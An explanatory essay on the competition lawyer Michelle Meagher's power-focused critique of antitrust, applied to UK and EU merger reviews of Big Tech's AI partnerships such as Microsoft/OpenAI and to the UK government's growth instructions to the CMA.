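# Michelle Meagher's critique of UK and EU competition enforcement toward AI

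## Who Michelle Meagher is and what she says is wrong with competition law

Michelle Meagher is a British competition lawyer and anti-monopoly campaigner. Competition law, called antitrust in the US, is the law against cartels, abuse of dominance and harmful mergers. Meagher argues that its enforcers judge large companies mostly by the prices they charge, when they should ask how much power those companies hold and whom that power harms. The main enforcers are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in the UK, which also handles consumer protection, and the European Commission in the EU. Both have had to decide in recent years how far to intervene in artificial intelligence, where many developers depend on a handful of very large US technology firms for money and computing capacity. These firms, known as "Big Tech", are Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and in some of the CMA's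 work also Nvidia. Meagher developed her theory with other industries in mind, including supermarkets, farming, taxis and social media.

### From City lawyer to campaigner

Meagher came to the subject as a believer in free markets. In *In Conversation with Michelle Meagher*, an interview with the Washington research centre Equitable Growth from about 2021, she calls her younger self a "teenage Thatcherite". She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and antitrust law at Georgetown. According to Competition Policy International's biography, *Michelle Meagher*, she worked for the law firms Linklaters and Allen & Overy, the International Finance Corporation (part of the World Bank Group), and two regulators, the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK's Office of Fair Trading, whose competition work passed to the CMA in 2014.

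Meagher dates her change of mind to 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Her mother's family came from a nearby district. Michael Kades, who interviewed her, recalls from her book that the doubt came to her while she was calculating market shares for a concentration index. The usual index, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a merger of two of them raises the index to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. The index is a useful warning about concentration in one market, but it does not measure safety in a supplier's factory.

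Penguin published her book, *Competition is Killing Us*, in 2020. The next year she co-founded the Balanced Economy Project with the journalist Nicholas Shaxson. She told Equitable Growth that the project would adapt American anti-monopoly arguments for other countries, help civil society groups intervene in merger and dominance cases, and offer regulators a counterweight to corporate lobbying. She is also a senior policy fellow at University College London's Centre for Law, Economics and Society and, according to ProMarket's *Michelle Meagher*, a senior fellow on monopoly and corporate governance at SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational corporations. The Balanced Economy Project and SOMO publish their own positions, which are not necessarily hers.

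### The three tools

Meagher's criticism concerns powers that the CMA and the Commission already hold.

| Tool | When it applies | In the UK | In the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | When firms come under common control or influence | CMA | Commission for the largest deals, national authorities for most others |
| Ban on abuse of dominance | After a powerful firm has acted | CMA, some sector regulators | Commission, national authorities |
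| Rules set in advance for digital firms | From the time the regulator designates a firm | CMA, for firms with "strategic market status" | Commission, for "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act |

Merger control is the power to review a deal and, if necessary, block it. To block a deal, officials must show that competition would be substantially weaker with it than without it. The Balanced Economy Project's *The New Fight against Monopoly Power* counts 14 prohibitions among nearly 6,500 mergers notified to the Commission since 2005, about 0.2%. That figure somewhat overstates the Commission's leniency because it leaves out deals that the parties abandoned under scrutiny and deals that the Commission approved only after the parties sold something off.

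Competition law bans the abuse of dominance but not dominance itself, so investigators have to define a market, prove that the firm dominates it, and then prove that the firm abused its position. In the EU, a market share of 50% raises a presumption of dominance, according to *Achieving Monopoly Related to AI*, by the law firm Steptoe. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but Meagher (2025) argued in *The Neo-Brandeisian Movement Must Build an Informational Infrastructure* that no such case had yet dealt a big company a critical blow on either side of the Atlantic. She cited a report that Big Tech could pay off its combined 2024 fines in under three weeks.

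Rules set in advance spare the regulator that sequence of proofs. Once the regulator has designated a firm, the firm must follow a set of duties even if no one has shown harm in its particular case. Brandenburger, Faull and McFarland report in *Antitrust in the Age of AI* that seven companies told the Commission in July 2023 that they met the thresholds of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). Five were American: Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The other two were ByteDance and Samsung. The UK passed its equivalent act in 2024.

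### Her theory, premise by premise

Meagher told Equitable Growth that competition lawyers assume good things happen when firms compete, and do not look at what motivates the firms. Company law and finance push directors to raise shareholder value. A firm under that pressure will make a better or cheaper product if it can. It will also try to monopolise its market, because a monopoly is more profitable, and shift its costs onto other people wherever it can get away with it. Economists call such costs externalities, and examples include river pollution and risks borne by workers. In her account, companies compete in all of these ways, so more competition between firms with these motives may also bring more of the damage.

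Her second premise concerns the consumer welfare standard, under which officials and judges assess conduct by its effect on consumers. Consumer welfare is hard to measure directly, so in practice they look mostly at price and output. Meagher traces the standard to the Chicago school of economics and to the American judge Robert Bork, whose book *The Antitrust Paradox* appeared in 1978. She thinks the reasoning is circular because it infers competition from low prices by assuming that only competition could have lowered them.

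Meagher (2019), in *Powerless Antitrust*, gives the history behind this. In nineteenth-century America, a company's charter could restrict its line of business, its capital and its ownership of other companies, and a state could go to court to dissolve a company that overstepped. The Sherman Act of 1890 and the Supreme Court's *Standard Oil* decision of 1911 shifted attention from the existence of corporate power to unreasonable conduct. From the 1950s onwards, Bork and others shifted it again, to efficient outcomes. She argues that each shift weakened the law's hold on the corporation. This history is American, and she told Equitable Growth that Europe's is different. As she acknowledges in the 2019 article, European law has long placed a "special responsibility" on dominant firms not to distort competition. Her history therefore fits the EU less well than the US, though the Balanced Economy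 Project holds that Chicago School ideas spread to Europe from the 1990s.

From these two premises she draws her most distinctive claim, that part of what merging companies present as "efficiency" is cost shifted onto somebody else. A firm that pays its suppliers late or its workers less lowers its own costs but saves society nothing. She does not say that all efficiencies are like this.

Enforcers should therefore look at power first. In her Guardian article *Monopoly power is running wild*, Meagher (2020) argues that a company has monopoly power when it can "skew outcomes in a market towards its own interests", and rejects the dictionary definition of a monopoly as a single seller. Apple meets her definition, as do the leading firms in car manufacturing, credit cards, broadband and airlines. She also complains that the CMA "even dropped 'Monopoly' from its title", which is not quite accurate.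 The word was in the name of an older body, the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, and was dropped in 1999, well before the CMA existed.

Meagher points to studies that find rising concentration and rising mark-ups, the gap between price and cost. On the wider harms, she acknowledged to Equitable Growth that researchers were only starting to measure whether monopoly worsens inequality, that she knew of nobody studying monopoly and climate change, and that the data on concentration outside the US were poorer. Monopoly could plausibly contribute to these harms, but she was asking for the research that would show how much.

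### A merger that squeezes suppliers

The two tests give different results in this made-up example. Two supermarket chains together sell 100 million litres of milk a year at £1.00 a litre. For each litre, they pay farmers 60p, spend 30p on transport and shops, and keep 10p. After they merge, most farmers in the region have no other large buyer, and the merged chain cuts the farm price to 50p. It lowers the shelf price to 95p and keeps 15p. For simplicity, sales stay the same.

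Shoppers gain 5p a litre, or £5 million a year. The chain gains another £5 million, and farmers lose £10 million. The gains equal the loss because the merger has only moved money from farmers to shoppers and the chain, without saving any lorries, fuel or labour.

An official who applies the price-centred form of the consumer welfare standard would clear a merger that makes milk 5% cheaper. Meagher would have the official ask who can now dictate terms to whom. In this case the chain can dictate terms to the farmers, and the price cut comes out of their income. She would count that as a reason to block the merger or attach conditions, even if every shopper were better off. She told Equitable Growth that this kind of harm "cannot be squashed into consumer welfare".

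That last claim is a little too strong. If 50p does not cover the farmers' costs, some will give up dairying, milk will become scarcer and the shelf price will rise again. An official who looked far enough ahead could therefore object on the consumer's behalf. In textbook monopsony, a dominant buyer also pushes the price down by buying less, and output falls. The standard does not cover a squeeze that farmers survive on thinner margins but cannot escape.

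Meagher's test becomes the harder one to apply if the supplier is a dairy company that sells most of the country's milk, rather than a farmer. The merged chain may then be the only buyer with enough power to bargain with it, and the same 10p cut may come out of the dairy company's monopoly profit. An official judging that case has to weigh one firm's power against the other's, and Meagher's definition includes no unit for measuring power.

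### What defenders of consumer welfare say

Defenders deny that the standard is as crude as Meagher suggests. They argue that officials who apply it properly ask whether prices would be lower, or quality better, without the merger, rather than whether prices are low, and that this comparison is not circular. Project DISCO's *The Curse of Tradeoffs* adds that the standard covers quality and output as well as price. It also argues that nobody has to take a merging firm's promises on trust, because if one merger fails to deliver the promised benefits, the next firms to propose one in a neighbouring market have to explain why theirs would be different.

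Another argument compares the two mistakes an authority can make. If it wrongly blocks a useful merger, the benefit never appears and so goes unnoticed, whereas a wrongly cleared merger may attract new rivals in time. Meagher replied in 2019 that dominant firms are seldom displaced, so the second half of the argument fails. She also objects that the argument starts from the question of how to restrain those who sue companies instead of how to restrain companies.

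Jacobson and Moore (2022), in *Antitrust Law Should Continue to Focus on Competition and Consumer Welfare*, accept that enforcement could improve, but expect a wholesale change of goals to harm the economy without reliably producing the intended social benefits. Their position is a serious one because taxes, labour law and environmental law address problems such as low pay and pollution directly. Meagher replies that powerful companies can evade or subvert these laws, and that antitrust was meant to deal with the power those laws leave unchecked.

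Free digital services are a difficult case for defenders of the standard. A search engine or social network charges its users nothing, so there is little for the price test to measure. Meagher wrote in the Guardian that UK spending on digital advertising came to £500 per household a year, with about 80% of it going to Facebook and Google. That share is roughly £400 per household, which people may end up paying through the prices of advertised products. Defenders can fairly answer that advertisers are customers too, and that the standard already covers overcharging them.

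### Where she parts from other reformers

Many critics of weak enforcement want more competition. Meagher told Equitable Growth that this group includes most progressive reformers, and that her own view draws the "strongest pushback" from them. She said markets are now so distorted that looking only at competition is a luxury; enforcers must deal with power first, and might return to competition as such much later. Her view is closer to that of the neo-Brandeisians, an American movement named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis and associated with Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. In the American Bar Association's *Finding Common Ground*, the antitrust scholar Jonathan Baker describes the movement as an attack on concentrated economic power itself, including the exploitation of small suppliers and workers and the political influence of the very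 rich. He notes that some of its proposals overlap with those of other reformers.

Meagher wrote in 2025 that authorities should bring cartel cases only against dominant firms. Most competition lawyers regard price-fixing as the clearest offence in their field, whatever the size of the firms, and a reformer who simply wants more rivalry would have trouble agreeing that small sellers may fix prices. She had earlier complained in the Guardian that the CMA fined a small seller of Justin Bieber posters over a cartel on Amazon's marketplace but left Amazon's own position alone. She also feared that drivers who unionised against Uber could break competition law if the courts treated them as independent businesses. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were workers.

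### Her remedies

Penguin presents the book as a framework for competition law that would, among other things, limit unfair mergers. Meagher has also called for Big Tech companies to share anonymised data with smaller competitors, and for company law that makes directors answer to workers, citizens and the environment as well as to shareholders. The data proposal is an ordinary pro-competition measure, meant to help rivals catch up, so she has not given up on competition as completely as her book's title suggests.

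Her more radical proposals concern the corporation itself. *Powerless Antitrust* suggests that competition authorities identify the most powerful companies and that a new corporations regulator hold each of them to a public charter, so that the right to incorporate would depend on serving the public interest. She names the UK idea of "strategic market status", then only a proposal, as a possible step toward such charters. She warns that chartering could build monopolies into government, so she also wants absolute limits on size considered. She cites as one model law professor Zephyr Teachout's proposal that firms worth more than $10 billion lose limited liability, the rule that protects shareholders from a company's debts.

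By 2025 she had sorted such measures into two groups. Extrinsic limits restrict what a company may do, and authorities must monitor companies and litigate to enforce them. Intrinsic limits cap how large, long-lived or wide-ranging a company may be, and work more or less automatically. She thinks intrinsic limits are neglected, and criticises the DMA for keeping break-ups as a last resort.

### The objection that "power" is too vague

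Nearly every business tries to skew outcomes in its own favour, as a corner shop does when it opens late on the one street with no competitor. Unless Meagher says how much skewing is too much, her definition lets the official who applies it, or the minister who appoints that official, choose the targets. A company then cannot know in advance whether a merger is lawful, and a court has little to check the decision against.

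Critics of the American movement have made similar objections. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Economics or Populism?*, accepts that antitrust law has problems but argues that anti-monopolists play down tangible economic harm in favour of abstract political concerns. Crane (2024), in *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, describes the change as replacing competition with a norm against domination. *A Tale of Two Populisms*, from the free-market institute AIER, warns against politicising antitrust for supposedly democratic ends. *Toward a Truly America First Antitrust* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, calls the shift a dangerous overreaction, on the nationalist right as much as on the left. Meagher herself has written that American lobby groups used the threat of antitrust action to intimidate investors who were selling their fossil-fuel holdings, which is the kind of abuse these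 critics fear. The groups did so under the existing law, however, so the consumer welfare standard had not kept politics out either.

She has published no full reply to the charge of vagueness. She comes closest in *Powerless Antitrust*, where she observes that measuring price effects case by case could be seen as requiring more meddling, arbitrary judgement and discretion than a charter, under which a company either complies or faces dissolution. Her later support for bright-line rules, which apply at a fixed threshold without weighing effects, is consistent with this argument.

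The reply works for rules about size, because anyone can check a company's turnover, but not for rules about power. An enormous firm can face strong rivals, and a modest one can control the one component that everybody needs. Meagher knows this, and in 2019 she preferred to tie a company's duties to its power "more directly" than to its size, which brings the discretion back. She has not settled how to combine a rule based on size, which is clear but doesn't measure power, with a test of power, which requires judgement. In 2025 she conceded that the neo-Brandeisians "must still flesh out" the theory and practice of their agenda.

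### What she has said about AI

Meagher herself has published very little about AI. The one clear instance is in *Harnessing Economic Competition for a Sustainable Europe*, which she wrote with Edouard Gaudot for the Green European Journal in July 2024. In a list of issues that competition enforcement will affect, they ask, "How is AI being used to spread climate disinformation?" They do not pursue the question. *Powerless Antitrust* (2019), the Guardian article (2020), the Equitable Growth interview (about 2021) and the ProMarket article (March 2025) do not discuss AI, although the last three deal with Big Tech. She may have said more in talks, podcasts or newsletters.

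Two other sources could be mistaken for evidence of Meagher's views on AI enforcement. The AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape* (2025), a report on the AI industry, includes "Michelle Meagher, SOMO" in a long list of names, but the listing doesn't show what she thinks. In *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI*, SOMO joined other civil society groups in asking the Commission to act swiftly to stop Big Tech from dominating generative AI. Meagher's fellowship at SOMO does not make that demand her own statement. Any verdict on the CMA's or the Commission's AI decisions attributed to her is therefore an inference from her general theory.

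## Whether merger reviews of AI partnerships were too weak

The CMA began studying AI before it reviewed any AI deal. In May 2023 it opened a review of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. *AI Foundation Models*, its first report, followed that September and proposed non-binding principles for the industry. Under these principles, developers should have continuing access to inputs such as data and computing capacity, the market should sustain a diversity of models, and customers should have a real choice in how they use them. Companies should also deal fairly, disclose the limits of their models and answer for what the models produce.

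Seven months later, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* (April 2024) that the agency had been curious at first but now had "real concerns". It worried that firms controlling key inputs might withhold them from rivals, that firms with popular search engines or office software might steer customers towards their own AI, and that partnerships might reinforce the power of already strong companies. An AI partnership here means an investment, cloud, licensing or hiring deal short of a takeover. The CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms: the five core Big Tech companies and Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips.

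Cardell conceded that competition authorities could have responded faster to the rise of the digital platforms. She suspected that companies had structured some AI deals to stay outside the merger rules. She promised to use merger control more, partly because the CMA could not otherwise find out what the more opaque deals contained. She also said that independent developers might need partnerships to succeed.

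### What the campaigners asked for

Meagher does not appear to have commented on the CMA's review or the merger decisions that followed, but the two organisations she is associated with did. The Balanced Economy Project said in *Civil society calls on the UK's CMA to investigate the Microsoft-OpenAI monopolisation* that AI was "rapidly tipping towards monopoly" and that Microsoft's claim to be an arm's-length investor in OpenAI was a fiction.

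The Balanced Economy Project, SOMO and eight other groups then wrote to the Commission. In ARTICLE 19's *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI 'partnership' merger inquiry* (2024), they argued that Microsoft had, or had acquired, "decisive influence" over OpenAI, which is the EU's test of control. On that view, the Commission only had to apply existing law to the deal.

SOMO also signed a broader joint submission to the Commission in 2024, with the AI Now Institute and six others but without the Balanced Economy Project. The signatories blamed "decades of underenforcement" for leaving AI's main resources in a few hands. But they conceded more about the law, writing that the decisive influence test sets a high bar and typically requires majority ownership. They asked for reform so that the Commission could examine minority stakes, as the UK and Germany already can. They also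 wanted a presumption that acquisitions by dominant firms are illegal unless the buyer proves them harmless.

The two submissions are hard to reconcile. If the test is too narrow to catch these partnerships, the officials who applied it in 2024 were not being timid, and the fault lay mainly with the legislators who wrote it.

### What the authorities decided

Before the CMA can ask whether a deal harms competition, it must establish a "relevant merger situation". One firm must have gained at least material influence over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy. The target's UK turnover or the firms' combined UK share of some product or service must also be large enough. The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting from completion or when the important facts became known, whichever is later. The Commission can review a deal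 only if it gives one firm control over another, so material influence is not enough, as Oxford Law Blogs (2024) explains.

Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight AI deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law.

| Deal | Authority | Ended | Result | Reason |
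|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/Mistral | CMA | May 2024 | Outside merger control | No relevant merger situation |
| Microsoft/Inflection | CMA | September 2024 | **Cleared on its merits** | A merger, but not harmful enough to investigate in depth |
| Amazon/Anthropic | CMA | September 2024 | Outside merger control | UK turnover and combined share too small |
| Google/Anthropic | CMA | November 2024 | Outside merger control | No relevant merger situation |
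| Microsoft/OpenAI | CMA | March 2025 | Outside merger control | No move from material influence to de facto control |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | Commission | 2024 | Merger review dropped | Microsoft had not gained control |
| Microsoft/Inflection | Commission | 2024 | No decision | Referral by member states closed |

Malloch, Green and Rudra, three lawyers at Linklaters, wrote in July 2026 that the reviews had all ended in "unconditional clearance". Every deal did go ahead without conditions, but an authority assessed whether the deal would damage competition only in Microsoft/Inflection, where it found that the deal would not do so seriously.

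The Inflection case also suggests that the CMA looked beyond companies' paperwork. Microsoft had hired some of the staff of Inflection, a developer of foundation models and a chatbot, and signed related agreements without buying the company. The CMA still treated this as a merger, which it cleared seven weeks after formally opening its inquiry (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* lists Amazon's rights to be consulted on significant business issues and to hear first of any possible change of control so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA never decided whether these rights gave Amazon material influence, because Anthropic's UK revenue and the two firms' combined market share were too small for the deal to qualify for review, as ABC News reported in *Amazon's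 $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. The turnover threshold was then £70 million. Since January 2025 the CMA has had an additional test, aimed at large companies that buy small ones, which does not depend on the target's turnover, so a similar deal might qualify for review today.

Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced that the Commission had dropped its merger review of Microsoft and OpenAI and would instead look at their exclusivity clauses under antitrust rules. According to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*, she also promised that hiring deals would not "slip through our merger control rules". But the Inflection deal escaped merger review when member states withdrew their requests for the Commission to take the case. They did so after the EU's Court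 of Justice ruled in September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission could not accept referrals from states with no power to review a deal themselves.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, step by step

The longest of these reviews is also the most revealing, because the CMA published its reasoning in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). UK law recognises three levels of control. A firm has material influence if it can affect another firm's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it holds a controlling interest. Moving up a level counts as a new merger, but gaining more influence within the same level does not.

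Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. The CMA's merger unit did not think the deal worth investigating, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft has since acknowledged that it held material influence over OpenAI from 2019. In February 2023 it sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI, which included a further $10 billion investment. The CMA again declined to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and still had no more than that. By the time the CMA changed its mind, the time limit for reviewing the 2019 acquisition of influence had passed.

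The CMA changed its mind because of events in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December. The only question left was whether Microsoft had moved up to de facto control of OpenAI.

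The evidence on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was mixed. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, with more than $13 billion invested, but had no right to appoint a director. It had long been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing capacity, and the CMA concluded that this allowed it to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft did not have even material influence. Later it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, which the CMA blacked out in the published text. In early 2023, OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

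On the other side, OpenAI had made a deal with Apple, added features for Google Drive, and raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors that included several new ones. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft, but that his executives and staff had also forced the board to take him back. It concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it.

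This took 15 months, although the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) dates the formal inquiry to 4 March 2025 and the decision to the following day. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut?*, attributes the delay to the volume of internal documents and to changes in the partnership during the investigation, possibly in response to it. The CMA had not examined whether the partnership raised competition concerns, and it warned that its decision was not a finding that there were none.

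Meagher's test of power could have led to a different result, though that is an inference from her theory. The CMA found that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial objectives, which comes close to her definition of monopoly power. An official applying her test would not need to find an increase in Microsoft's control since 2019 and could examine the exclusive computing and licensing terms directly. The answer would still not be obvious, because OpenAI was strong enough to renegotiate. Reducing Microsoft's influence would also have strengthened a company that was itself the leading developer of foundation models, much as in the case of the supermarket chain and the dairy company.

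### Did the law fail, or the enforcers?

The OpenAI chronology is the best evidence of the law's part in this. When Microsoft gained its influence, OpenAI had no UK sales, so the deal would almost certainly have failed the size tests for review even if the CMA had wanted to act. By the time OpenAI was large, the influence was no longer new. An investor that enters early and stops short of de facto control can therefore avoid review both times without hiding anything. Germany's competition authority had much the same problem. ARTICLE 19 reports that the authority found Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but could not require notification because the deal had missed a German threshold.

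The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) argues that the legal definition of a merger leaves firms "enormous leeway" to design deals that avoid the appearance of control.

Enforcers nevertheless had some discretion. The CMA wrote that no "bright line" separates material influence from de facto control. Its best opportunity to open an inquiry was probably February 2023, when Microsoft was investing $10 billion and OpenAI had no other large cloud supplier and none of its later investors. The CMA did not open one then, so it did not see the internal documents that it later found so informative. When it decided the case, it asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI at that time, and gave particular weight to changes made during the investigation. One can read those changes as a success, since OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft without a ruling. They also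 allowed the CMA to close the case without having to decide whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI a year earlier.

According to Vaithyanathan, Brazil's authority went further and ordered a review of Microsoft/Inflection, even though the deal fell below the revenue thresholds, because in economic substance it looked like an ordinary acquisition. Brazilian law expressly allows such reviews, a power the Commission lacks.

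Macfarlanes suggests that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious review when the government wanted growth. The campaign group Foxglove alleged political pressure, as TechRadar reported in *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Neither claim shows that the legal conclusion was wrong. On the published evidence, the law explains most of these outcomes, and the enforcers' caution mattered mainly in the OpenAI case, more in 2023 than in 2025.

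Legislators could widen the test, but Vaithyanathan, who is sympathetic to the idea, accepts that a standard broad enough to catch dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment. Startups would then have to wait for approval of harmless funding rounds.

### The case that there was little to stop

Sceptics think the authorities were right to let the deals through, whatever the legal route. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research centre critical of expansive antitrust, argues that years of investigation have found neither durable market power nor demonstrable harm. *Big Tech rivalry could be the key to competition in AI* (2024), from the Centre for European Reform (CER), found that many of the expected barriers to small developers had "proven surmountable". Barnett (2026), a legal scholar who questions the usual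 assumptions about market power, points to the billions of dollars invested since ChatGPT appeared and the millions of developers who have entered the market.

Their case is strongest on the partnerships themselves. Training a leading model costs more than most young companies can raise, and a large technology firm can supply both the money and the computers. Menon (2024), in *Microsoft UK executive sees merger control as 'blunt tool'*, reports that Microsoft's UK competition director, Kristina Barbov, compared the arrangements to telecoms companies sharing a network. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI more than three years before ChatGPT was released. If an authority had blocked that investment to preserve OpenAI's independence, OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere, or Google might have had one fewer serious competitor.

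### The market in late 2026

Competition between models has turned out stronger than the CMA feared in 2024. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Two developers that took Big Tech's money now have higher-ranked models than their backers. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks a model from Anthropic first and OpenAI's newest model second, ahead of any from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. If the partnerships were meant to keep the smaller partner from becoming a serious rival, they have not worked.

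Customers also have alternatives outside this group. Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight field in early December. The Record (November 2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies adopting such models. The House chairmen want to keep the models out of federal contract work, so this source of competition depends partly on politics.

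Falling prices do not settle whether the reviews were too weak, because in a technology that improves this quickly, prices can drop steeply and still be higher than they would be with more suppliers. Epoch AI's figure also measures the cost of getting a certain performance from a model, which gives little information about who earns the margin on the chips the model runs on.

The critics' case is strongest at those lower layers. Narechania and Sitaraman argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that several layers of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated. The CMA provisionally found in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had strong positions in the specialised cloud computing that AI needs. A developer who switches models may well stay with the same cloud company, and one who switches cloud companies may still be renting Nvidia chips.

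OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing, though Microsoft also disclosed a stake of about 27% in the company. Vaithyanathan sees the new arrangement as dependence in another form. That seems too harsh, because Microsoft can no longer hold back essential computing, which was its most effective means of pressure. Vaithyanathan argues more convincingly that new developers must still turn to the same three or four companies for money and computing, and that a supplier can learn a good deal about a rival from the rival's bills.

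Blocking the partnerships would not have removed this concentration, since Nvidia and the cloud companies would have sold to the same developers anyway. It might have limited how far these companies extended their position into other parts of the industry, a question the authorities now face again. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, describes Nvidia's $12.93 billion agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other makers' chips. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate because they fear Nvidia will steer open-source developers towards its own hardware.

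Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face is an outright takeover, so its influence over the company is not in question. The obstacle to EU review is again the target's size. Review normally requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover above €250 million each, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. Nvidia has already gone to court over the EU's 2024 review of its purchase of Run:ai, which was also below the threshold, and a judgment is due in December 2026.

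## The UK government's growth instructions to the CMA and the charge of capture

Meagher's explanation for weak enforcement centres on corporate influence and does not depend on the law being badly drafted. She told Equitable Growth that competition policy had become a "technocratic exercise" conducted away from public scrutiny, and an industry of lawyers, economists, advisers and lobbyists. In Europe, she said, the language of monopoly had dropped out of public debate. She argued that an "extremely effective corporate lobby" had shaped how people understood the law over several decades, largely because nobody of comparable strength argued back, and she asked whether anyone besides the lobbyists was visiting the authorities.

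This is usually called regulatory capture, which means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Meagher describes a capture of ideas, in which even honest officials can absorb the companies' view of what a harmful merger looks like. Companies can also gain influence through a regulator's staff and leaders, for instance when a former executive becomes its chair, or through the ministers who set its priorities and choose that chair. Since late 2024, when the government began pressing the CMA to support economic growth, critics of the agency have mostly focused on its leaders and ministers. Meagher gave her interview about three years earlier and does not appear to have commented on these later events.

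### How the CMA lost its chair

On 24 December 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer, Chancellor Rachel Reeves and Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds wrote to regulators about growth. They asked the CMA for five measurable commitments that would raise business confidence and improve the investment climate within a year.

The CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, replied on 13 January that the agency was "fully supportive" (Bokkerink and Cardell 2025). They offered to study markets on which the rest of the economy depends, use the CMA's new digital powers, root out bid-rigging in public contracts, advise on industrial strategy and improve the agency's own procedures. They also announced a Growth and Investment Council to bring in business groups and investors. But they did not accept that competition policy was holding growth back, and argued that gains in innovation,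 investment and productivity spread and last only where competition works and consumers can make real choices.

Ministers wanted more and called the heads of the regulators to Downing Street that week. There, according to a Financial Times report cited in Morningstar's *UK CMA boss stepped down over "different approach", says chancellor*, they raised concerns about how the CMA treated sectors they considered important for growth. Bokkerink left on 21 January. Reeves said in Davos that regulators were independent and that he had decided to step down. She also suggested to Bloomberg, as the law firm Willkie recounts, that he did not fully "share the mission and the strategic direction" of the government. Together, her remarks are hard to reconcile with an ordinary resignation. As he left, Bokkerink warned that the CMA must not become vulnerable to "short term expediency or vested interests",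 words an MP quotes in the Business and Trade Committee's *Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority* (2026).

His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, the director of the Natural History Museum, who had worked for Amazon from 2011 to 2020 and run its UK business for the last four of those years. Parallel Parliament's *Competition and Markets Authority Chairman Debate* (2025) records the junior business minister Justin Madders defending the choice to MPs by citing Gurr's business background and the government's wish that every regulator focus on growth. Civil Service World's *Ministers oust CMA chair* reports that Reynolds said he wanted regulators "supercharging the economy with pro-business decisions". Asking for pro-business decisions goes further than setting priorities, because an agency that decides cases on the evidence cannot promise in advance which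 side its decisions will favour.

Within days the Labour Growth Group, a body of about 110 MPs and ministers, urged Gurr and Cardell to carry out a "rapid review" of all the CMA's ongoing work, according to City AM's *New CMA chair to take pro-growth approach after Reeves intervention*. That work still included the inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI.

### The strategic steer

A strategic steer is a non-binding statement of priorities that a government normally gives the CMA once in a parliament. The Department for Business and Trade published this government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* on 15 May 2025. Ministers wrote that the CMA must "at all times properly and independently exercise its statutory functions". Where it has discretion over which cases to open or which remedies to seek, they asked it to consider prioritising interventions that help growth and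 investment. They also asked it to avoid duplicating action by foreign authorities that already deals with a problem in the UK. In markets driven by new technologies, they said, the CMA should take particular care to put growth and innovation first, and should support the government's AI plan.

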